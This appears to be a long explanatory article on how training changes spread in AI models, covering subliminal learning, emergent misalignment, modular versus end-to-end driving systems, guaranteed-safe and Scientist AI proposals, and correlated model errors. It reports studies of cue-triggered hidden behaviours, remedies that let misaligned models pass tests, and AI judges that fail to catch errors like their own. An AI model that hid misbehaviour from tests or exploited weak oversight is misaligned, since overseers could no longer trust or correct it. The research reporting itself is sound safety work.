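Developers with access to a model's internals may be better able to predict how a change will affect its behaviour elsewhere. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

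### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer who removes every harmful example from the training data may still pass on an unwanted trait. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on the rest. Afterwards the student often named the owl as its favourite animal, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning.

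Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, describe Cloud's theoretical explanation, which depends on teacher and student starting from the same weights. In a simplified version, training first moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any text, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each output depends on each weight. A training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's moves the student's weights by about ηJᵀJΔ. Multiplying this movement by Δ gives

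Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²,

which cannot be negative. So the student moves towards the teacher, or at worst neither towards it nor away, even if the text has nothing to do with owls. A student with other starting weights has a different J, and the guarantee no longer holds, even if the two networks have the same layout.

Tang and colleagues tested this with small Pythia transformers. All the models in the table have the same architecture and training text, but some differ in their random starting weights or in the order of the text. A control student was trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference. The gain is the rise in the student's probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal.

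| What teacher and student also shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| starting weights and order of text (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| order of text only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Therefore, neither a shared architecture nor the same training text is enough for strong transfer. A shared architecture isn't strictly necessary for transfer either, because a few preferences passed weakly between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different designs. Exceptions can be large, as with one student in the bottom row that gained 61 points.

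Skills can pass between models in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher model that had learned to count letters in words. A student from the same base model, trained only on the teacher's answers to other prompts, reached 59.8% accuracy on that task, while a control student stayed at 26.6%. A student from a different base model, Nemotron 3 Nano, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Direct training brought that base model to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

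*Beyond Owls* changed the architecture as well as the weights, so the Pythia experiment is better evidence of what the teacher and student must share. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the effect is mostly confined to one model because the student learns an internal direction that imitates the teacher's instruction, and part of that direction is specific to the model. Traits that steering could not produce in a model also did not pass to it through numbers, so developers could use steering to predict transfer. Tang and colleagues found the same link in their own data, but it disappeared once they controlled for the strength of each teacher's preference.

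A preference can pass between unrelated models more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, note that in such cases readers can often find subtle traces of the preference in the text. The finding about shared weights therefore applies best to data that has no connection with the trait.

A test can also miss the trait. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained student models on numbers with their standard introductory prompt in place. When tested with the same prompt, one student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals. Without the prompt, it did so in 13%, not far above the original model's 9%.

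Screening training data is an incomplete defence for similar reasons. For ten of their datasets, Chen and colleagues kept only examples that showed a chosen failure but were not flagged by a safety monitor. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 1,000 of these examples could still make it misbehave in other ways.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can make flawed data more harmful. In their experiments on small models, some flawed data containing a certain cue had little effect alone. Once they mixed in clean data of the same kind without the cue, the models learned a hidden behaviour that appeared only when the cue was present. Their explanation is that the contrast lets the model connect the behaviour to the cue instead of to the task as a whole. Because the harm can depend on the rest of the training set, a developer who inspects each batch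 separately may miss the problem. The effect also appeared in a simple image classifier, so it isn't specific to transformers.

### Good training spreads too

Shared weights also let developers correct behaviour in situations they never trained on. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. When they instead used 120 correct answers about health, the score fell to 0.5%, even though the misalignment had come from code. If each task had its own weights, developers would have had to correct each set separately.

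The repair was uneven. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour stayed slightly above their original level. The model trained on health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Unrelated good examples seem to suppress the general misbehaviour better than they remove the habit of writing insecure code that started it.

Narrow training may also spread good behaviour in a model that was not already misaligned. Zershaaneh Qureshi calls this possibility "emergent alignment" in a summary of an interview with Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence from an earlier stage of training. The text used in pretraining affected how often models later misbehaved, and a model trained on extra material about well-behaved AI misbehaved substantially less often.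 But all four models in the study became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports, and their worst answers were about equally extreme.

Attempts to improve a model's behaviour can have side effects. In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic describes AI agents that searched for better ways to train faults such as deception out of models. Anthropic considers the results encouraging but warns that the training may have damaged abilities that nobody measured. It also hasn't tested whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

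### Keeping a change in place

Developers can reduce unwanted spread, though doing so usually has drawbacks. One method is to filter the training data. Chen and colleagues did this with UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations that had already passed OpenAI's filter. They removed examples that their forecasts had helped to identify, which reduced misalignment on multiple-choice tests in most comparisons. In longer, open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

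Lowering the learning rate also helps. Schreiber and Goldstein could not save intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of its original value. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task.

Another method is inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask for the bad behaviour during training so that the model learns to misbehave on request instead of in general. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment in which it reduced misalignment from about 20% to 3%, but prompts that target the behaviour can bring much of it back. Domingues and colleagues warn that some remedies hide misalignment in this way, so the model passes the usual tests but misbehaves when the context resembles its training.

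The most natural precaution is to limit how far fine-tuning can move the weights, as Soligo and colleagues did with their penalty. LoRA, a common and cheap form of fine-tuning, has a similar effect. It leaves the original table of weights W₀ alone and learns a correction,

W = W₀ + (a/r)BA,

where a is a scaling constant and B and A are two thin tables whose shared dimension r is called the rank. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a correction of rank 1 has 8,192 adjustable numbers, and full fine-tuning has almost 17 million.

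For subliminal learning, this precaution backfires. Nief and colleagues had concluded that the effect was strongest at middle ranks and vanished under full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a suitable learning rate for each rank, and found that the effect was strongest under the tightest restriction, rank 1. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Penalties on the size of the change also strengthened the transfer, as did more data. With enough data, even full fine-tuning transferred the preference.

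Feng and colleagues suspect that restrictions favour simple solutions, and that a general preference for cats is a simpler way to match the teacher's numbers than thousands of small adjustments. Soligo and colleagues' method, by contrast, penalised the general solution more than the narrow one. A developer therefore can't assume that a restriction which contains one kind of side effect will contain another, and has to test for each separately.

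## Were systems built from separate parts easier to predict and control?

Engineers can limit side effects by building a system from modules, separate parts that each do one job. Each module passes on its results through an interface, a defined form such as a list of words or a table of distances. Retraining one module does not change the other modules' weights.

Imagine a program that pays invoices in five stages. It finds the text on a scanned page, reads the characters, works out which number is the total, checks the supplier's bank details and sends the money. If each stage is right 99% of the time and the stages fail independently, the chance that all five are right is

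0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951,

so about one payment in 20 goes wrong. A single network that went straight from scan to payment might do better. But when the program pays £7,800 instead of £1,800, an accountant can look at what each stage passed on and find that the second one misread a digit. Engineers can then test that stage alone on thousands of other digits. They can also calculate in advance that raising it to 99.9% would bring the whole program to 96.0%.

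The assumption of independence matters less here than it seems. If all the stages failed on the same blurry pages, 99% of payments would be right, and if no two stages ever failed on the same page, 95% would be. A more serious problem is that each stage's 99% may come from a test with clean inputs, while in use the stage receives whatever the previous one produced. Parts can also do what their designers asked and still fail in combination. Interfaces discard information too. If the second stage passes on only its best guess, 7, the third can't use the fact that 1 was almost as likely, even though adding up the items on the invoice would have shown which was right.

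Some separate parts are simple enough to be proved correct. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, always behaves as specified. Nobody has a worst-case guarantee like that for the behaviour of a large language model. But seL4 has only about 8,700 lines of C code, and the project took around 20 person-years. The proof also assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which translates the code for the processor, work correctly.

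### Expert systems

Many people suppose that older AI was predictable because anyone could read it. Expert systems, the leading commercial AI of the 1980s, are a good test of this. Engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics, had several hundred. One went roughly like this: if the patient has a blood infection, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that they are *Bacteroides*. If another rule supported the same conclusion with a strength of 0.4, the program combined the two as

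0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82.

Doctors could ask how MYCIN had reached a conclusion, and it would display the rules it had used. It also performed well in a 1979 test by Victor Yu and colleagues, in which eight specialists assessed treatments for ten patients with meningitis. They rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty.

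In 1984, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, described how MYCIN could fail at the edge of its field. If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. That would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were over unless the doctor knew to treat the diarrhoea too.

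The rules also explained less than they appeared to. William Clancey, who tried to turn MYCIN into a teaching program, discussed a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The rule did not include the reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. A doctor who had only the rule could not judge when a child was ill enough to justify an exception.

Size also made these systems harder to predict and control. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to work out which components each order needed. By 1987 it had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, according to Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen. That many rules form about 19 million pairs that might interact. An engineer could read any single rule in a minute and still not know how adding another would change the system's behaviour.

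Expert systems were predictable in one important respect, more because their scope was narrow than because their rules were readable. MYCIN could recommend the wrong drug, but only from a fixed list, and no input could make it write malware.

### Driving in four stages

Self-driving cars allow a closer comparison, because companies now run systems built in different ways on public roads. In the classic design, a perception module turns sensor readings into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. A prediction module estimates where each object will go, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking.

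A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 illustrates both the weakness of this design and its main benefit. An Uber test car's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. The perception module kept switching its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and other object. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it had little basis for predicting that she would cross the lane. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the human safety driver was not watching the road. Herzberg died partly because of how the modules worked together, but federal investigators could reconstruct the sequence because the car had recorded what the modules passed to one another.

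Tesla has since given up most of its hand-written driving code. InsideEVs quotes Elon Musk as saying that version 11 of the company's Full Self-Driving software had over 300,000 lines of C++ and version 12 had basically none. An end-to-end network took over city driving in 2024 and highway driving at the end of September that year, according to Fortune (2025).

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, concedes that the modular approach was "so much easier to debug". He says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that its difficulty was putting human values into code. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* gives some of his examples, such as whether to drive around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. A programmer would have to weigh a splash against the risk of a collision for every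 depth of puddle and every view of the road. A network can learn the trade-off from how people drive.

The network can also learn drivers' bad habits. When Musk demonstrated version 12, the car slowed down at a stop sign but rolled over the line. According to Elluswamy, Tesla's data showed that only 0.5% of people stop completely. In version 11, an engineer could have looked for the instruction about stop signs. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) point out in *Autonomous decisions* that Tesla instead had to remove rolling stops from the training data. They conclude that the hand-written code and its bugs have moved into data preparation, where bugs may be harder to find.

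### The case for compound systems

Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz lead Mobileye, which sells driving systems built from several learned models and some fixed rules. They therefore have a commercial interest in the debate, but their arguments are more detailed than most. *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2023) begins with what society should demand of a self-driving car. One example is how fast a car should pass parked vehicles on a residential street, where a child might run out. They think the public, through regulators, should have a say in that trade-off between safety and delay, which is difficult if nobody can find where the system makes it. They also want engineers to be able to fix a repeatable mistake immediately without making the car worse at something else. Fine-tuning a single large network can't guarantee this,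 because it can also change how the car behaves in other situations.

A later essay by Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz applies the trade-off seen with convolution to driving. Built-in assumptions reduce the number of training examples a system needs but may limit its accuracy. They admit that describing the road as a list of objects and lanes leaves things out, but the system then needs fewer examples. For instance, cars pass a rare type of farm vehicle parked beside the road far more often than they meet one directly ahead. A network that has to identify every vehicle can learn from all of these sightings, while a network trained only to steer learns little until the vehicle is in its way. An end-to-end network can get the same benefit if engineers give it a second output that lists the objects around it, and Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz suspect that Tesla has done this.

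The essay also calculates how long it might take to remove rare failures by collecting more data. Suppose a car's remaining faults are 1,000 different situations, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in any hour of driving. Together they cause one failure every million hours. To reach Mobileye's target of one failure every ten million hours, engineers have to fix 900 of them. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day will encounter about one such situation a day, and the essay estimates that fixing all 900 would take around three years.

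Even that is too optimistic on the essay's own assumptions, because the remaining situations turn up less often as their number falls. With k of them left, the average wait for the next is 1,000/k days, so the total is

1,000 × (1/1,000 + 1/999 + … + 1/101) ≈ 2,300 days,

or 6.3 years. The calculation also assumes that each fix works and creates no new fault. However, it does not count against end-to-end networks alone, since modular cars have rare failures too, and nobody knows how many there are of either sort.

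Mobileye tries to cover some dangers with rules that no network has to learn from examples. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) gives the example of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and a colleague published in 2017. The minimum gap to the car in front is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

where v is the following car's speed, u is the leading car's speed and ρ is the response time. The rule assumes that the following car might accelerate at up to a during the response time and will then brake at b or harder, while the leading car can brake at B at most. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with a response time of half a second and values of 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b and B, the gap comes to about 40 metres.

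As long as the assumptions hold and the car responds as the rule requires, it cannot run into the back of the car in front. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a regulator could debate and change each number in it. But the rule depends on the perception module for the speeds and the distance. If that module misses a white lorry against a bright sky, the rule lacks the measurements it needs to keep the car from hitting the lorry.

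### Waymo's combination

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, started with many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for tracking cars. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the result "modular spaghetti" that becomes "unmaintainable at scale". XCON's engineers had similar trouble maintaining their rules. Waymo moved to fewer, larger models, which can use more data and computation.

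Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with three large parts. The first quickly combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The second, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, it can prompt the car to take another route even if the lane is clear. The third, a decoder, uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose a path.

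Engineers train the parts together, with error signals flowing all the way back from the decoder. The parts exchange learned vectors, but the system also produces a readable description of objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. A separate layer in the car checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

This arrangement recovers some of the information that a hand-designed list of objects would lose. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that nobody can list all the variables a good driver needs. Engineers can still test whether the readable description includes every cyclist in a scene. But a correct description does not prove that the decoder relied on it, because the decoder also receives the vectors, which people cannot read directly. The checking layer tests paths against physical limits and traffic laws, but Waymo describes it as AI-based,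 so its approval is probably not proof that a path meets them.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, says pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that the standards he recommends would also favour Waymo, which has had more than 15 years to develop its testing. GM's *Compound AI* likewise proposes keeping end-to-end learning but adding constraints, basic physics and the rules of the road.

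Understanding AI suggests that the companies exaggerate their differences. Wayve, a British company that advertises a single driving model, includes a "safety expert sub-system" in its own diagram. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, and that such a system may still have modules. The choice is therefore less stark than it was when Tesla deleted its C++ code, and companies now disagree mainly about how many parts to use and whether something outside the main network should be able to reject its decisions.

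### What the crash records show

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, studied about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes that would normally be reported to the police than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the cars' rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

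Waymo's own figures, which cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. The human figure is adjusted for unreported crashes, and the adjustment may not be right for every city. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) also mentions critics who object to comparing cars that carry expensive sensors with all human-driven cars, many of them old. They think such figures mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking.

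Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. In July 2026 the company announced more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At the human rate in Waymo's figures, people would average about 1.4 injury crashes over that distance and would have none about a quarter of the time (e^−1.43 ≈ 0.24). So even if "notable" covered every injury, the announcement was weak evidence that the cars were safer than people.

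By the end of September, Tesla's driverless fleet had covered nearly two million miles. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a blogger critical of Tesla, counted 24 driverless crashes in federal records and mentioned one that put someone in hospital. If that was the only injury crash, the rate is 0.5 per million miles, slightly below Waymo's. But with only one event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 2.8.

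The full set of 24 crashes also isn't comparable with Waymo's injury crashes, because companies have to report even very minor crashes. In 43 Tesla robotaxi reports, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. In *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS researchers judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes they examined, from several companies, were serious enough to report to the police. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, since no other company had published its driverless mileage. They also wrote that coding crash descriptions by hand will not be sustainable as the fleets grow.

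The two fleets also differ in much besides the design of their software.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million by June 2026 | nearly 2 million by the end of September 2026 |
| Sensors | cameras, lidar and radar | cameras |
| Remote staff | advise the software | can drive the car |

Tesla does not disclose how often its remote staff take over, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, so outsiders can't tell how often the software gets stuck. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that Tesla also kept its crash descriptions out of the public data until spring 2026. Even with perfect records, a difference in crash rates could come from the sensors, the maps, the choice of streets or the amount of testing. The data show that a system with structured outputs and an independent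 check can be safe on average, but not that the structure makes it safe.

Waymo's problem with school buses is more informative about control. US traffic rules clearly require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. In December 2025, after its cars had repeatedly failed to stop, Waymo announced a software recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, and said it believed recent fixes were sufficient. It refused to suspend service in school districts (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is nevertheless examining further incidents in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026. Waymo's engineers knew which behaviour was wrong and had a system with testable parts, but they still had trouble correcting it.

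### Comprehensive AI Services

Some researchers want to build much more powerful AI from separate parts. Eric Drexler described one version in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in January 2019. He argued that researchers were already building systems that each perform a limited task using limited time and resources, whereas many people expected advanced AI to be a single general agent pursuing its own long-term goals. He called the eventual collection of systems Comprehensive AI Services. One service might design a bridge, another check the design and a third estimate its cost, while others would develop new services. Drexler argued that together they could do anything a general agent could, without any of them needing broad goals.

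Drexler thought building AI from separate parts would make it easier to control. People could set competing services to check one another's work, limit the information each received, and stay in charge of the overall plan. Progress would probably also have been easier to follow if developers had automated tasks one at a time.

The main objection is that adapting a general model has turned out to be much cheaper than training a separate model for every task. Suppose a company wants to automate 1,000 tasks. Training a specialised model for each task at $10 million would cost $10 billion. Training a general model for $1 billion and adapting it to each task for $100,000 would cost $1.1 billion. Once the general model is trained, all 1,000 tasks become affordable to automate at about the same time, so people get less warning. Services adapted from one model can also inherit the same flaws, which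 makes them worse at checking one another.

Drexler wrote just before OpenAI released GPT-2, when fine-tuning a language model was still a new idea. Parts of his forecast have held up. Companies run many copies of a model in different roles, and they sometimes compress a general model into a specialised one because it is cheaper to run. But his safety argument depended on the services having separate knowledge and abilities, and copies of one model have the same knowledge and abilities even when they are assigned different roles.

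### Guaranteed safe AI

A group including David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed a different separation in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The AI system itself can remain hard to understand, but three understandable parts are built around it. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier must prove that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least prove an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

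Mobileye's rule for following distance is a small example. Its world model is the physics of two braking cars, its specification is that the rear car must not hit the front one, and its proof is a page of algebra. Any kind of planner could propose the speeds, as long as something enforced the rule.

The objection that Andrew Dickson and others have pressed is that such a proof applies to the real world only as far as the world model is accurate. If the proof limits the probability of harm to ε, and there is a probability δ that the model is wrong in some important way, then

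P(harm) ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a billion and δ is 1%, the overall limit is still about 1%. Engineers can make δ small for two cars in a lane, but to do the same for a system that gives medical advice to millions of people, they would need an accurate model of bodies, families and hospitals, and a definition of harm that covers all of them.

Supporters reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that developers could start with confined settings such as power grids. Finding the proofs has also become easier now that AI models write long proofs in Lean. But a better prover doesn't reduce δ, which may account for nearly all of the risk in an open-ended setting.

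### Scientist AI

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has also proposed separating prediction from action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use these theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. The system would have no goals of its own. It could help scientists, or act as a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by other AI systems.

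To judge a proposed action a after seeing data D, the guardrail would average over the theories T that fit the data:

P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(T | D) · P(harm | a, T).

Suppose three theories have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the chance that an action causes harm under them is 0%, 1% and 60% respectively. The weighted average is 3.25%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the action because of the least likely theory, even though the most likely one implies that it is perfectly safe. This caution depends on the system having generated the third theory and given it a sensible weight.

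The main objection is that users can easily add agency back. A user can write a script that queries the predictor for the action most likely to achieve some goal, carries it out, reports the result and repeats. Together the script and the predictor form an agent, though neither is one alone. Bengio has acknowledged this danger, so the proposal also relies on rules about who may use such a system and how. Companies still have strong reasons to build agents, because customers will pay for completed work.

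Using the Scientist AI as a guardrail partly answers the commercial point, since companies could keep their agents and have the Scientist AI check them. But it would then have to predict the consequences of an action about as well as the agent does. A weaker predictor could approve a harmful plan because it did not foresee the harm.

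## Do models built alike make the same mistakes?

A guardrail that checks another AI system adds safety only if it catches what the other system misses. Likewise, getting a second opinion or trying another bank after one has refused a loan helps only if the second system doesn't repeat the first one's mistake. Two systems are less likely to fail on different cases in a monoculture, where many decisions rest on the same or very similar models.

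Suppose three models are each wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases, and a majority vote is wrong in 2.8%. If their errors coincide, all three are wrong in 10% of cases and the vote is no better than a single model. Real models fall somewhere in between. For two models with the same error rate p,

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p),

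where ρ is the correlation between their errors, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. With p at 10% and ρ at 0.5, both models are wrong in 5.5% of cases, compared with 1% if they were independent.

The same correlation makes each model's failures easier to predict from the other's. In this example, an engineer who sees one model fail on a case can put the other's chance of failing on it at 55% rather than 10%, so testing one model partly tests the other. But the correlation necessarily also makes the second model less likely to succeed where the first fails, so people who rely on both have a weaker backup than they think.

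### How a better ranking can lead to worse hiring

Monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a simple model of hiring. Two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for every firm that uses it. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

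In a small example of what can go wrong, three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, one of the noisy ranking models Kleinberg and Raghavan consider, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's relative probability by a fixed factor below 1. If the factor is 0.5 for the human evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm, a human puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average worth of the person a firm hires.

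| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Whatever its rival does, a firm gains by using the algorithm. So both use it, and both end up with 6.18 instead of 6.21.

The loss falls on whichever firm hires second. With a shared ranking, it gets the second candidate on the list, who is worth 5.00 on average. If both firms had used their own evaluators, it would have got a candidate worth 5.27 on average, because its evaluator sometimes spots the best candidate after the first firm has passed them over. The theorem is that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm with this effect, provided two conditions hold. The first is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better, on average,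 than the second candidate on the same list. The other is that the firm that hires second must do better when its rival ranks less accurately.

The loss in the example is only about half a percent, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that such losses are limited. If every source of advice is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one, firms that each choose what is best for themselves still get at least half the value of the best coordinated choice. The proof considers the people the firms would hire under the best arrangement. Some already work for a rival when a firm's turn comes, so their value still counts towards the total. The others are still available, so a firm could have hired someone at least as good, on average, by switching to another source of advice. One of these groups must hold at least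 half the value. If biased rankings break the condition, the guaranteed share shrinks gradually as the violation gets worse, and the loss is unlimited only if the bias is unlimited.

Both papers measure the total value of the people hired. If a shared ranking places an applicant too low, every employer may reject them, which harms that person badly but barely changes the total.

### How often language models share an error

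In these hiring models, two sources of advice are either identical or independent. Language models from different companies are neither. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how alike the errors of more than 350 models are. They used the recorded answers of 71 models to 14,042 exam questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, and those of 349 open models to 12,032 harder questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. They also had 20 models score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions.

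Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions both models got wrong, and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the average pair matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average pair matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for guessing.

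They then estimated how much various characteristics raised the rate of matching, holding the others fixed. The figures in the table are percentage points.

| What the two models have in common | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| the same company | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| the same "architecture" | 7.6 | not recorded |
| accuracy one standard deviation above average | 5.0 | 13.6 |

Accurate models tend to make the same mistakes even when their companies and architecture labels differ. Using mixture-of-experts layers made no clear difference.

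The word "architecture" is misleading here because Kim and colleagues took it from a Hugging Face label for the software needed to run a model. Nearly all the models labelled "Qwen2" are fine-tuned or merged versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, so they share trained weights as well as a layout. The "Llama" label covers many descendants of Meta's Llama models, but also Falcon3, Yi and an early DeepSeek model, which other companies trained separately. The 7.6 points therefore mostly measure the effect of a common base model and don't isolate the effect of a shared layout.

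Sharing a base model is the clearest way for systems to inherit the same faults, as Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2021. Two of Meta's models, one of which appears to be the other with vision added, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. But the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy's team fine-tuned from the same weights differed widely on sentences unlike their training data. Customers also can't always tell which models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them.

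To see what this might mean for job applicants, Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same ranking, 75% would get none. Some of the excluded applicants were probably poor candidates for all the jobs, so not every exclusion is a mistake.

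The results were more mixed when each firm could hire only one person. Firms did worst when they all used a single model, because more of the applicants whom people had rated highly were left without a job. They did best when they used the newest model from each of five companies. These models were more alike than a random selection, but also more accurate, and the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Applicants who received offers did better under a single model, since several firms wanted them and they could choose. But applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant only about twice as likely to find a job when all firms used one model, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

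### When AI systems check each other

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another. Kim and colleagues tested this by treating one model's answers as the answer key. The judge marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had chosen the same one. As a result, judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company or family. They underrated stronger models, because they marked right answers wrong on questions they had missed themselves.

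Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether using a judge from another company solves the problem. They started from a measure called error consistency,

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected),

where "observed" is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and "expected" is the share that their accuracies alone would produce. Two models that are each 90% accurate should match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, k is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability that each model gave to each option.

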